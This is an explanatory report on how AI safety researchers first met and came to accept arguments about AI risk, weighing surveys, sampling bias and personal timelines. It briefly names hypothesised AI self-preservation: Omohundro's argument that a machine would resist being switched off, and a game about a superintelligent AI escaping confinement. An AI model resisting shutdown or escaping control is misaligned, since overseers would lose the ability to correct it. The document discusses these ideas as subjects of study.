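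Of these experts, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for Omohundro's idea. Those who knew less about safety tended to worry less. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

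He may be right, but the correlation doesn't show it. People who are already worried have a reason to read about safety, so their concern could have led to their familiarity with it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, but warn that people may think about it because they are concerned.

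Field's sample is a further problem. About 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded his work. Knowing the vocabulary is part of their job, and they presumably chose it because they were worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Ten or so safety researchers could produce much of that correlation by themselves. It would be stronger evidence if it held among the academics alone.

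Just over half of Field's experts agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Since 63% didn't really know the term "instrumental convergence", at least one in seven must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name.

Field's experiment was a better test than his correlations. He randomly assigned each person to read one of four short passages: Russell on alignment, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the arguments had no clearly larger effect than the *Wired* article. This is weak evidence against the power of arguments to change minds. But only 87 people went on to answer the questions, about 22 per passage.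 They also read for five minutes at most, whereas Tallinn read Yudkowsky's blog at length and Karnofsky argued with people for years.

In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. An impressive new system could do a lot to change their minds, because it could suggest that AGI is closer than they thought.

### Which people fit which explanation

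Arguments best explain why the field's early members became concerned. Yudkowsky and Tallinn were convinced before deep learning worked, and Legg was already worried when he forecast it. But anyone who joined before there were impressive AI systems must have been someone whom arguments could persuade, so these early members don't show how most AI researchers would respond to arguments.

The evidence from about 2012 to 2022 is mixed. Krueger had read some of the arguments before 2012, but deep learning made the danger seem closer. Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he found that AI researchers had no good answer to the argument. Krueger also remembers that AI professors began coming to him with fears of human extinction in 2021, and that more came in 2022, when language models were improving quickly but ChatGPT had not yet been released. The 2022 survey shows no matching rise in the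 median response, but worried professors would naturally seek out Krueger, so his experience may not be representative.

Working systems better explain the reversals of 2023 than arguments do, but the people who changed their minds already knew the argument. Bengio had known it for eight years without acting on it, so the argument alone was not enough to persuade him, nor was GPT-4 alone enough to persuade LeCun. Among published researchers generally, the median estimate of the chance of disaster had not changed before 2024, so there was little change for either explanation to account for.

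Surveying the same people repeatedly would give better data. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 mostly reached different people each time, and the typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. Older researchers could have become more worried while calmer newcomers kept the median unchanged. Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, but that was too early to measure the effect of ChatGPT. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that repeatedly questions the same experts.

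Such a panel could separate the explanations if its organizers asked each member three things: when they first came across the argument, how likely AGI is within twenty years, and how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives. A new system should mainly change the second answer, as it did for Hinton. A persuasive argument about control should change the third, even in a year when AI made little progress. The organizers couldn't randomize which researchers see a new model, but they could question members just before and just after a major release. They could also give a randomly chosen half of the members a serious course of reading instead of five minutes with a magazine article.

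## Whether people came to the concern alone or through others

The organisers of such a panel could also ask each member how they first came across the argument. Some would say a friend explained it, some that they read it, and a few that they worked it out for themselves. The answers would help an outsider judge how much weight to give the number of people who are now worried.

Suppose that someone who thinks carefully about AI on their own is twice as likely to conclude that it is dangerous if it is as they would be if it weren't. One such conclusion should then double a reasonable onlooker's odds that AI is dangerous. If ten people reach it separately, the odds double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. If one person reaches it and nine others take that person's word for it, the odds still only double.

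Most real cases lie in between, because people who hear an argument usually examine it a little. If each of the nine checks it well enough to multiply the odds by 1.2, together the ten people multiply the odds by 2 × 1.2⁹, or about 10, which is about a hundredth of what ten separate discoveries would give. Even separate discoverers can share a mistake, for example if they all grew up with the same science fiction.

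Muehlhauser's chronology includes few people who plausibly came to the concern on their own before 1993. Far more people were concerned by the 2010s, and one of the field's main funders asked some of them how they became concerned.

### How people first heard of the ideas

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Eli Rose, 2021) describes an invitation-only survey that Open Philanthropy ran in the autumn of 2020. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers looked especially valuable, invited 242 people and offered each $200. It got 217 replies, a high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

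The survey asked how people first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which covered effective altruism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the rationalist community's ideas about improving the world. The median age at first exposure was 20, and the median year was 2015.

Open Philanthropy read through the answers and found that a friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36% of first exposures (79 of 217). The contact was central in about a quarter of all cases. In the rest of the 36%, the contact played a smaller part. For example, a friend might have mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. If the person loved the story and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the story rather than the friend. Someone else could have recommended it, but another book might not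 have had the same effect.

Some of the other 64% gave unclear answers, and most of the rest came to the ideas through something that somebody else had written or said. Several credited the popular blog *Wait But Why*, whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, so even readers who found the post without help got Bostrom's argument second-hand. Four people searched Google for something about careers with an impact and found material written by effective altruists on the website of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

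Thirteen respondents (6%) described coming across two sources separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and some only later learned that the two were connected. The true figure is probably higher, since the survey didn't ask about this. Finding two sources separately doesn't show that the idea was discovered twice. Karnofsky of GiveWell was arguing with Yudkowsky on LessWrong in 2012, so these two sources were in contact. If two websites both got an argument from Yudkowsky, a person who reads it on both is still relying on one thinker.

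No individual had introduced more than two of the respondents, which counts against the idea that a few persuasive recruiters built the field through one-on-one conversations. A few authors could still have been influential, because dozens of friends could all have been reading the same blog.

### Hearing about effective altruism or about AI

A more basic limitation of the 2020 survey is that it did not cover AI risk separately. Many people who discovered effective altruism in the early 2010s would have heard mainly about charities for the very poor. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, respondents' three favourite charities were the three GiveWell recommended, all of which worked on poverty or disease, and MIRI came fourth. Interest in AI rose in later surveys of the movement, and *EA Survey 2020* shows a steady fall since 2015 in the priority respondents gave to global poverty.

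A student who first heard of effective altruism in 2015 could therefore have spent a year or two thinking about malaria before hearing about superintelligence. Two respondents learned of the movement in a Princeton class taught by the philosopher Peter Singer, who is best known for his work on poverty and animals. Reading about Harry Potter would not obviously have exposed someone to AI risk either.

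The survey could also have made the opposite error by missing people who came to the concern alone. Someone who worked out at 14 that intelligent machines might be dangerous, then found LessWrong at 20, would appear in the results as having first met the ideas at 20, because the survey had no reliable way to detect the earlier thought.

Not all the respondents worked on AI, either. Rose sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do, and AI was one of several fields. A large group were undecided, partly because many of them were young.

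A survey about AI alone would be more useful. The organisers of a series of AI safety events mentioned one in a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, and offered to share the results privately. In it, 70 people answered detailed questions about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'".

### What people say shaped their careers

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She works on the team that funds student groups, courses and conferences, and wrote the article to persuade more people to run such projects.

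The survey asked people to name the four most important influences on their current careers, without giving them a list to choose from. They could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. These are some of the answers from 329 people:

| Influence | Number who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
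| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |

MacAskill, like Singer, is a philosopher whose books have brought many people into effective altruism.

Comparing these figures with the ones on first exposure doesn't show that student groups matter more than books, because the two questions are about different things. For example, a student might read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 15 and move on to LessWrong. At 19 he joins a university group, where friends argue with him about AI until he takes it seriously, and at 21 an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuades him to apply for an internship. He would truthfully name the Harry Potter story if asked how he first heard of these ideas, but might well name the group, the adviser and the internship if asked what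 shaped his career.

The question about first exposure covers how Tom first heard of the problem, and the one about careers mostly covers how he came to work on it. Neither covers when or why he became convinced. Bostrom's 4% is therefore poor evidence that his arguments had little effect. If Tom's friends had read *Superintelligence* and repeated its arguments to him, Tom would credit his friends.

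Credit for a group can also mislead about where someone first heard of the ideas. In the 2020 survey, 155 respondents had had some contact with a local group, and Rose notes that a fair number had founded or run the groups they said had helped them. Running a group may well have deepened their interest, but the founder of a student group on effective altruism must have heard of effective altruism somewhere else.

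The groups were also fairly similar. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit given to groups. Among respondents, 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities. People who have such similar educations and read many of the same authors are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### How precise is the 25%?

In 2023, 82 of 329 people named a university group, which is 24.9%. If those 329 had been a random sample of a much larger population, the usual 95% interval would be

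24.9% ± 1.96 × √(0.249 × 0.751 / 329)

The square root is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.7 points, so the interval runs from about 20% to 30%.

The formula accounts for chance error in a random sample, but this sample wasn't random. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* explains that pollsters can write to a random sample of Americans because they know where Americans live, but nobody has a list of effective altruists, so the organisers looked where they knew how to find them. Bergal's colleagues likewise found their respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run the kinds of programme their survey covered.

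Suppose 1,000 people work on these risks, and 142 of them would name a university group. The survey reaches 40% of those 142, because the organisers know them through such groups, but only 20% of everyone else. Its respondents would then include about 57 people who name a group and 172 who don't, giving a figure of 25% when the true figure is 14%. If the organisers had instead been half as likely to reach people who would name a group as everyone else, the same 25% would correspond to a true figure of about 40%.

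Both 14% and 40% lie well outside the interval. Asking ten times as many people in the same way would narrow the interval to between 23% and 26%, but wouldn't reduce the bias. Nobody knows how uneven the real invitations were, and a factor of two is only an illustration, but it doesn't seem too large for a survey that recruited partly through the organisations it covered.

### Who was missing

Both surveys heard almost entirely from people who had stayed. Rose says the 2020 data are mainly about success stories and reveal little about people who started down this path and left it. This makes it hard to judge how much the respondents' agreement counts as evidence. An argument accepted by 200 of the 300 people who examined it has much stronger support than one accepted by 200 of 2,000, but a survey of only those 200 would look the same in both cases.

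The 2020 survey also favoured fairly recent arrivals. Open Philanthropy sought people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017, because it wanted to learn which programmes were working at the time. This mostly excluded people who had been prominent for longer, as well as the very newest, whom the advisers didn't know yet. Rose thinks most of the influences the survey recorded date from 2015 to 2018. Bergal says the 2023 survey mainly captured 2020 to 2022.

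The funder also had an interest in the answers. Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grants, some of its advisers worked for organisations listed in the questionnaire, and it could see who had given each answer. Bergal reports that 60% of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. This could mean that her team had achieved a great deal or that it had surveyed many people it already knew. She acknowledges that respondents may have had the funder's programmes in mind, and says her team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data.

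The 2020 results show how much a question's wording can matter. When respondents chose from a list of 34 influences, Open Philanthropy came first or second. When they named influences unprompted, it came 13th or 15th. Open Philanthropy reported this with some embarrassment and advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking. A closer look at 50 respondents found that about a fifth had given inconsistent answers to the two kinds of question. The figures in Bergal's table come from an unprompted question, which is the better kind, though everyone answering knew who was asking.

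The survey's invitations are the biggest obstacle to using it to learn whether people came to the concern alone. Open Philanthropy deliberately chose people familiar enough with the community not to find its questions strange. An engineer who had worked out the danger alone and had never met an effective altruist had almost no chance of being invited, so the survey could have found very few such people however many there were.

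### Separate discovery in the 2010s

Some people may have become concerned on their own. Two of Bergal's interviewees recall thinking in their youth that advanced AI could be dangerous or needed careful handling, before they knew of anyone working on it.

But the idea that clever machines might be dangerous is easy to come up with. Samuel Butler had it in 1863, and anyone who has seen a film about killer robots has been exposed to it. Omohundro's argument is much more specific: a machine would resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving its goal. Even if a thousand people had arrived at the vague worry separately, that would add little support to his argument, and we can't tell from either survey how many people arrived at the specific argument.

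The surveys still suggest fairly clearly that people who joined in the 2010s, at least those the funder knew, typically met the ideas as students, through friends, websites, books and existing groups. *EA Survey 2017 Series*, which drew on a wider set of effective altruists, also found that people had historically most often joined through personal networks, and that LessWrong had been an important source of newcomers for several years. The surveys would have to be very strongly biased for most people to have reached the concern independently.

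However, the influence was spread out. None of the 34 items received more than a tenth of the total, and the most influential scored about 40 times as much as the least influential. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter more than a hundred times as much as the rest. Removing any one item would probably have slowed the field's growth without stopping it. That makes the growth look less accidental, but it adds little evidence that the danger is real, because so many of the groups, books and websites passed on the same few people's arguments.

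Bergal thinks that many more people entered the field through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often come across AI safety directly. Some of them will have heard of it from the news.

The surveys provide almost no evidence of how the founders of the 2000s became concerned. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg were all concerned before *Wait But Why*, 80,000 Hours or the Harry Potter story existed. The 2020 questionnaire defined its subject as ideas that had emerged or grown in the previous 10 to 15 years, so these three, who had helped to create those ideas, would have had trouble answering it.

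The old mailing lists are better evidence for that period, though they have a similar gap. They show Bostrom and Yudkowsky arguing in 1998 about the values of superintelligent machines, but by then each could already have been influenced by the other or by Vinge. It is much harder to tell from the lists which ideas either man had before he joined.

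## How widely the personal dates vary

Very few people in this history left a clear record of all four dates. The table covers the nine people whose paths to becoming concerned are already familiar, and seven others. "By" marks the latest year that fits the evidence, italics mark dates that rely on someone's memory, and a dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| Person | Exposure | Conviction | Public statement | Entry |
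|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | by 1997 | by 1998 | 1998 | 2002 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | by 1998 | *2002–03* | by 2008 | 2000 |
| Shane Legg | – | by 2009 | 2009 | 2010 |
| Jaan Tallinn | *2006–10* | by 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
| Stuart Russell | 1995, or by 2009 | *2013* | 2013 | 2016 |
| Holden Karnofsky | *2007* | *2015* | 2016 | 2015 |
| David Krueger | *2007–12* | *2012* | by 2023 | *by 2016* |
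| Geoffrey Hinton | by 2015 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | by 2015 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | by 2011 | – | by 2023 | 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | *by 2013* | – | by 2019 | *by 2013* |
| Jan Leike | *2012* | – | – | by 2018 |
| Ajeya Cotra | – | – | – | by 2020 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | *2015* | – | – | *2022* |
| Ryan Kidd | *at school* | *about 2020* | – | *by 2022* |
| Julia Wise | *2011* | *2017* | by 2022 | – |

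Some of these entries could reasonably be different. Russell may have encountered the argument at any time between the first edition of his textbook in 1995 and the third in 2009. Karnofsky wrote in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks, five years before he became convinced. Tallinn's date of entry would be earlier if giving money counted as work. Krueger's 2015 email to his research group wasn't public, so his first public document here is the extinction statement he proposed in 2023.

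None of this does much to narrow the spread. Bostrom was convinced by 1998, and Hinton and Bengio in 2023, twenty-five years later.

### Entering in the 2010s

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped to invent the method of training AI systems on people's rankings of their answers. He told TIME that he had been thinking about alignment "for a pretty long time". In an August 2019 interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that six years earlier he had "reasoned incorrectly about lots of things" to do with alignment. He therefore already had views on alignment by 2013, four years before he joined OpenAI.

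Jan Leike was a master's student working on software verification in about 2012, when he began reading online about what to do with his career. He says in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that this reading got him interested in AGI and its safety. He then wrote a doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can't be built because it would have to run every possible computer program at once. According to 80,000 Hours, he moved to Bostrom's institute and then to DeepMind, where he was working by 2018, and became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021. He does not say in the 2019 account when he came to think the danger was serious.

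Amodei had encountered the idea of AI risk by the time of Karnofsky's call with Tallinn, and *Concrete Problems* dates his entry into the field, but his record also doesn't show when he became convinced.

Ajeya Cotra, who did research on AI for Open Philanthropy, has talked about her career at length, but her row is almost empty. She told 80,000 Hours that she fell "headfirst into the EA rabbit hole" at 13 and joined GiveWell when she graduated in 2016, largely because it had thought hardest about which charities were best. She doesn't say there when she first heard that AI might be dangerous. She does say that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have gone to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that didn't exist in 2016, and then tried to join a safety group. The date a person entered the field therefore depends partly on which jobs existed when they were looking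 for one.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also collected short accounts from people whose work it values. Marius Hobbhahn was handed a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. To prepare for safety work, he took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then a master's and part of a doctorate in machine learning. He first did safety work in 2022, on the side, and later founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

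Ryan Kidd read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at school without expecting AGI soon. He came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, while doing a physics doctorate in Queensland. His interest in catastrophes moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, to AI. He later joined the pilot of MATS, which he has helped to lead since late 2022.

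### How long the gaps are

For six people, the evidence is good enough to measure the time between exposure and conviction:

| Person | Years from exposure to conviction |
|---|---|
| Russell | 18, or at least 4 |
| Karnofsky | 8 |
| Hinton | at least 8 |
| Bengio | at least 8 |
| Wise | 6 |
| Yudkowsky | at least 4 |

The median gap between first meeting the argument that human extinction may be coming and believing it is eight years, or seven if Russell first met it in 2009. These six people are a poor guide to how long people usually take, because a sample like this tends to miss anyone who believed the argument at once and had no gap to notice, and it can't include anyone who never believed it. Tallinn took at most about four years and may have taken a few weeks.

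Part of the delay came from expectations about timing, as Kidd and Hinton both thought for years that AGI was a long way off. *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* recalls that Yudkowsky's arguments for rapid progress seemed reasonable on first reading, but also like something "a smart person could say to make anything sound plausible". Concrete progress later helped settle the matter, including AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

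Yudkowsky is the only person in the table who clearly entered the field before he was convinced of the risk. The gap was two or three years. Some people who join student groups now follow a milder version of this path. One researcher, Adam, had assumed that superintelligence would be frightening but wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. He joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he became convinced that the problem was urgent. His friends were influencing him at the same time, so it's hard to say how much they or the models contributed.

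The time between becoming convinced and saying so publicly varies just as much. Russell, Hinton and Bengio spoke up within months. Karnofsky took about a year and a half, and Wise published her account five years after she changed her mind, though she encouraged other people to consider such work in the meantime. Legg says he was worried well before DeepMind was founded. If he was worried by 2001, the earliest plausible year, he waited eight years before his Halloween talk.

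The three who spoke up quickly were eminent scientists, and Hinton left his job before doing so. Krueger, a new master's student, kept quiet at the start of his course, and DeepMind's first safety researcher feared for his career. People seem to have kept quiet when they had more to lose, although a handful of cases can't establish that. If so, public statements make the concern seem to have begun among famous people, when junior people may have held it earlier and said nothing.

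### Why Julia Wise took six years

Julia Wise, who works in the effective altruism movement, learned about AI risk in the summer of 2011, when she read a lot of LessWrong. She could see how a misaligned AI might be the end of everything, but she did not take the danger seriously until 2017.

Wise (2022) explains in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* that she was devoted to global health and didn't want it to have a competitor. Donating to MIRI seemed to be the only thing a worried person could do, and she didn't understand how MIRI's work would help. The people who worried about AI "all seemed to be California tech guys", which wasn't her culture. She didn't spell out any of these reasons to herself at the time. She consciously thought that the end of the world might not be so bad, given how much suffering there is, and that she didn't know what anyone could do about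 it.

In 2017 a friend of Wise's at work became alarmed about how soon advanced AI might arrive. The friend had once worked for an early version of MIRI, but she was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, and Wise considered her one of her own people. Once Wise started to care, she looked again at existing work and found AI policy projects that made more sense to her. Having children also made the future feel more important to her.

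Wise draws the lesson that a subculture may be right even if it puts you off, and that her annoyance with "AI people" should have warned her that she wasn't thinking clearly. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who was feeling more sceptical about AI risk than he had for a long time, replied in 2024 that her story supports almost the opposite lesson. He said that a friend she identified with had made her feel worried, and that she had neither studied the arguments nor found experts to defer to. Wise answered, "Yep, that's all true", and said that people do in practice choose which arguments to examine for arbitrary, tribal reasons.

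Becker-Kahn has a point, and it affects how to read the gaps in the table. A gap of six or eight years between exposure and conviction isn't necessarily a period of careful thought, so its length alone doesn't make the conviction more impressive. Wise mostly didn't think about the subject during hers. Neither her delay nor the way it ended is evidence for or against the argument.

Accepting the argument didn't always end the resistance. Erin Braid wrote in a comment on Wise's account that she read Yudkowsky's posts in about 2012 and quickly agreed that a misaligned superintelligence could go very badly. But for years she resented how prominent AI was in effective altruism, because she thought it put people off a movement that could save more children from malaria. Judging by her behaviour, an observer would have dated her conviction much later than 2012.

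Social ties can also keep someone undecided. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a Finnish data scientist describes joining an effective altruism group in 2018 and hearing there about AI risk, which sounded to her like science fiction. At first she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Then she decided she wasn't clever enough to work on the problem anyway, and later that pandemics were more likely. Then she noticed that she found disasters plausible mainly in subjects she knew nothing about. She read *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible* and took a course, but in 2022 she still had no settled view. This was partly because she was afraid of concluding that AI risk *didn't* matter, since by then she belonged to a community in which many people thought it did.

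Unlike Wise, whose social circle kept her from believing the argument, this woman was in one where rejecting it was awkward. There must be many people like her who heard the argument and never made up their minds, and a table of when people became convinced leaves them all out.

### How far to trust the dates

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she had made her first grant in mid- or late 2023. A moment later she said it must have been 2022, because the grant was part of the emergency funding after FTX collapsed, when she made about fifty grants in roughly six weeks. Those weeks were among the most hectic of her career and only three years in the past, but she misdated them by a year until she connected them to an event with a known date.

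Krueger made a more consequential mistake. He first wrote that Russell had begun speaking publicly about AI risk within a year after *Superintelligence* came out. In his next post he corrected this, noting that Russell had spoken on a panel in 2013, before the book. The date was only slightly off, but the error reversed the order of events, and a reader would naturally suppose that Bostrom's book had prompted Russell to speak. Krueger had cared intensely about this subject at the time, but he still needed Russell's list of public appearances to get the date right.

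An error of a year or so hardly matters for the longest gaps, such as Karnofsky's, which was long whether it lasted seven years or nine. It matters a great deal for claims about causes, because *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and the first big open letter all came within a single year.

Exposure is probably the least reliable date, since people may not notice it. In 2016, two years before she joined her group, the Finnish data scientist played a hacker in a role-playing game who had to decide whether to let a superintelligent AI out of confinement. Afterwards the organisers explained that a real researcher's thought experiment had inspired the game. She thought it was lucky that nobody would have to worry about such a thing in real life. She remembered the evening because the game had moved her. Somebody who had found it dull would now, in good faith, give 2018 as their date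 of exposure.

People also have a reason to remember an earlier date, because an early conviction that was embarrassing in 2012 now suggests foresight. Someone unsure whether they began to worry in 2009 or 2013 has a motive to settle on 2009, even if they are being honest. Bengio's recollection is more trustworthy in this respect because he has nothing to gain from saying he ignored the warnings. Krueger's account of their 2015 emails also supports him.

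Another weakness of the Hobbhahn and Kidd accounts is that they are summaries by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of what the two had said. A Coefficient Giving employee chose the two as successful cases and lightly edited the summaries. The accounts are probably right in outline, but a summary of someone's memories is a poor source for the order in which their doubts disappeared.

### Was Krueger the second?

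Krueger's claim to be the second person to go into AI largely because of extinction risk shows how hard it is to tell who came first. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised his internship, had done so a couple of years earlier.

One earlier person would be enough to refute the claim, and there are several candidates. In 2000, Yudkowsky set out to build AI to save humanity from nanotechnology, so he was already motivated by a fear of extinction, though not from AI. Legg began his doctorate on machine intelligence in 2003 and may have been worried by then. Bostrom's institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Leike changed subject at about the same time as Krueger, but neither gives a precise enough date to establish who was first.

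Krueger's claim is almost certainly false if read broadly, but it might be true if by "the field of AI" he means only mainstream research groups. That definition would exclude Yudkowsky and perhaps the staff of a philosophy institute. Krueger could add that Legg went back to university because he expected AGI, not because he feared it. The claim would then cover very few laboratories.

Settling the narrow version would take a document from before 2013, such as an application or an email, in which someone says they are going into machine learning because AI might kill everyone. Few people would have written that down. Krueger said little when he arrived in Montreal, and he found out about Evans through a personal connection. If others had entered earlier for the same reason, they would have had the same motive for keeping quiet, so Krueger's not having heard of them is very weak evidence that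 they didn't exist.

### Does an early date show good judgement?

People sometimes cite early dates as credentials, with some justification. It took little independence of mind to worry about AI in the summer of 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Someone who reached the same view in 2003 had to follow an argument that most experts ignored, about machines that didn't exist.

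Some early believers also made forecasts that held up. Legg's 2009 slide about the early 2020s describes what happened fairly well. Yudkowsky claims that his early view of how important AGI would be has held up better than most people's. He gives similar credit to Hassabis and Amodei, who were right early on about how far deep learning would go.

But people remember the early believers whose subject became important. Suppose 1,000 people each choose one of ten startling predictions at random, and one of the ten comes true. About 100 of them will seem to have had foresight, though they only guessed. Members of the early internet communities held plenty of startling views. Many worried about nanotechnology as well as AI, and Wise recalls that people on LessWrong were keen on cryonics, which she thinks deserves much less attention than AI safety. Members of these communities didn't choose their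 beliefs at random, but to judge someone's foresight we still need to know what else they predicted.

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) reviewed the forecasting record of Yudkowsky, who by then thought it virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel pointed to Yudkowsky's old forecasts about nanotechnology and about building AGI before 2010, and concluded that his record was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

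On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That's a fair request, as he was 21 or 22 in 2001 and has explained his mistakes at length. But discounting his forecasts from those years also means discounting his early start, so his record would begin in about 2002.

People have also erred by expecting AI too late. A LessWrong post of December 2025, reproduced in part in Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about ajeya cotra*, criticises Open Philanthropy for centring its thinking as late as 2020 on Cotra's estimate that AGI was about thirty years away. That date is still far off, but progress since 2020 makes it look much too late. Karnofsky, who led that work, had known the argument since 2007.

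Being early helped researchers even less in choosing what to do. Christiano once thought that a safe AI would have to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it would mostly be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences, so that people stayed informed and could correct the AI, as he told Wiblin and Harris. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his mistake during his doctorate was getting lost in technical details that mattered for publishing papers but applied less well to real systems.

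For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Nine thought it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that early writers had imagined an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the leading systems at the time of the interviews got their abilities from enormous amounts of data. Four interviewees thought too many people simply adopted the views of a few leaders.

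Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying that theory was the best anyone could do when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. This is a good defence of the effort, but without such models the theorists also had little chance to find out where they were wrong. Nobody from MIRI, the organisation that most needed defending, was available for McLean to interview.

Five of the 17 thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably a bad thing, even though early concern about safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Daniel Filan compared it to discovering that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT alerted governments and the public.

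Early dates also don't settle disagreements among early thinkers. Hanson and Goertzel have been discussing advanced AI for as long as almost anyone who is worried about it, and neither accepted Yudkowsky's version of the argument.
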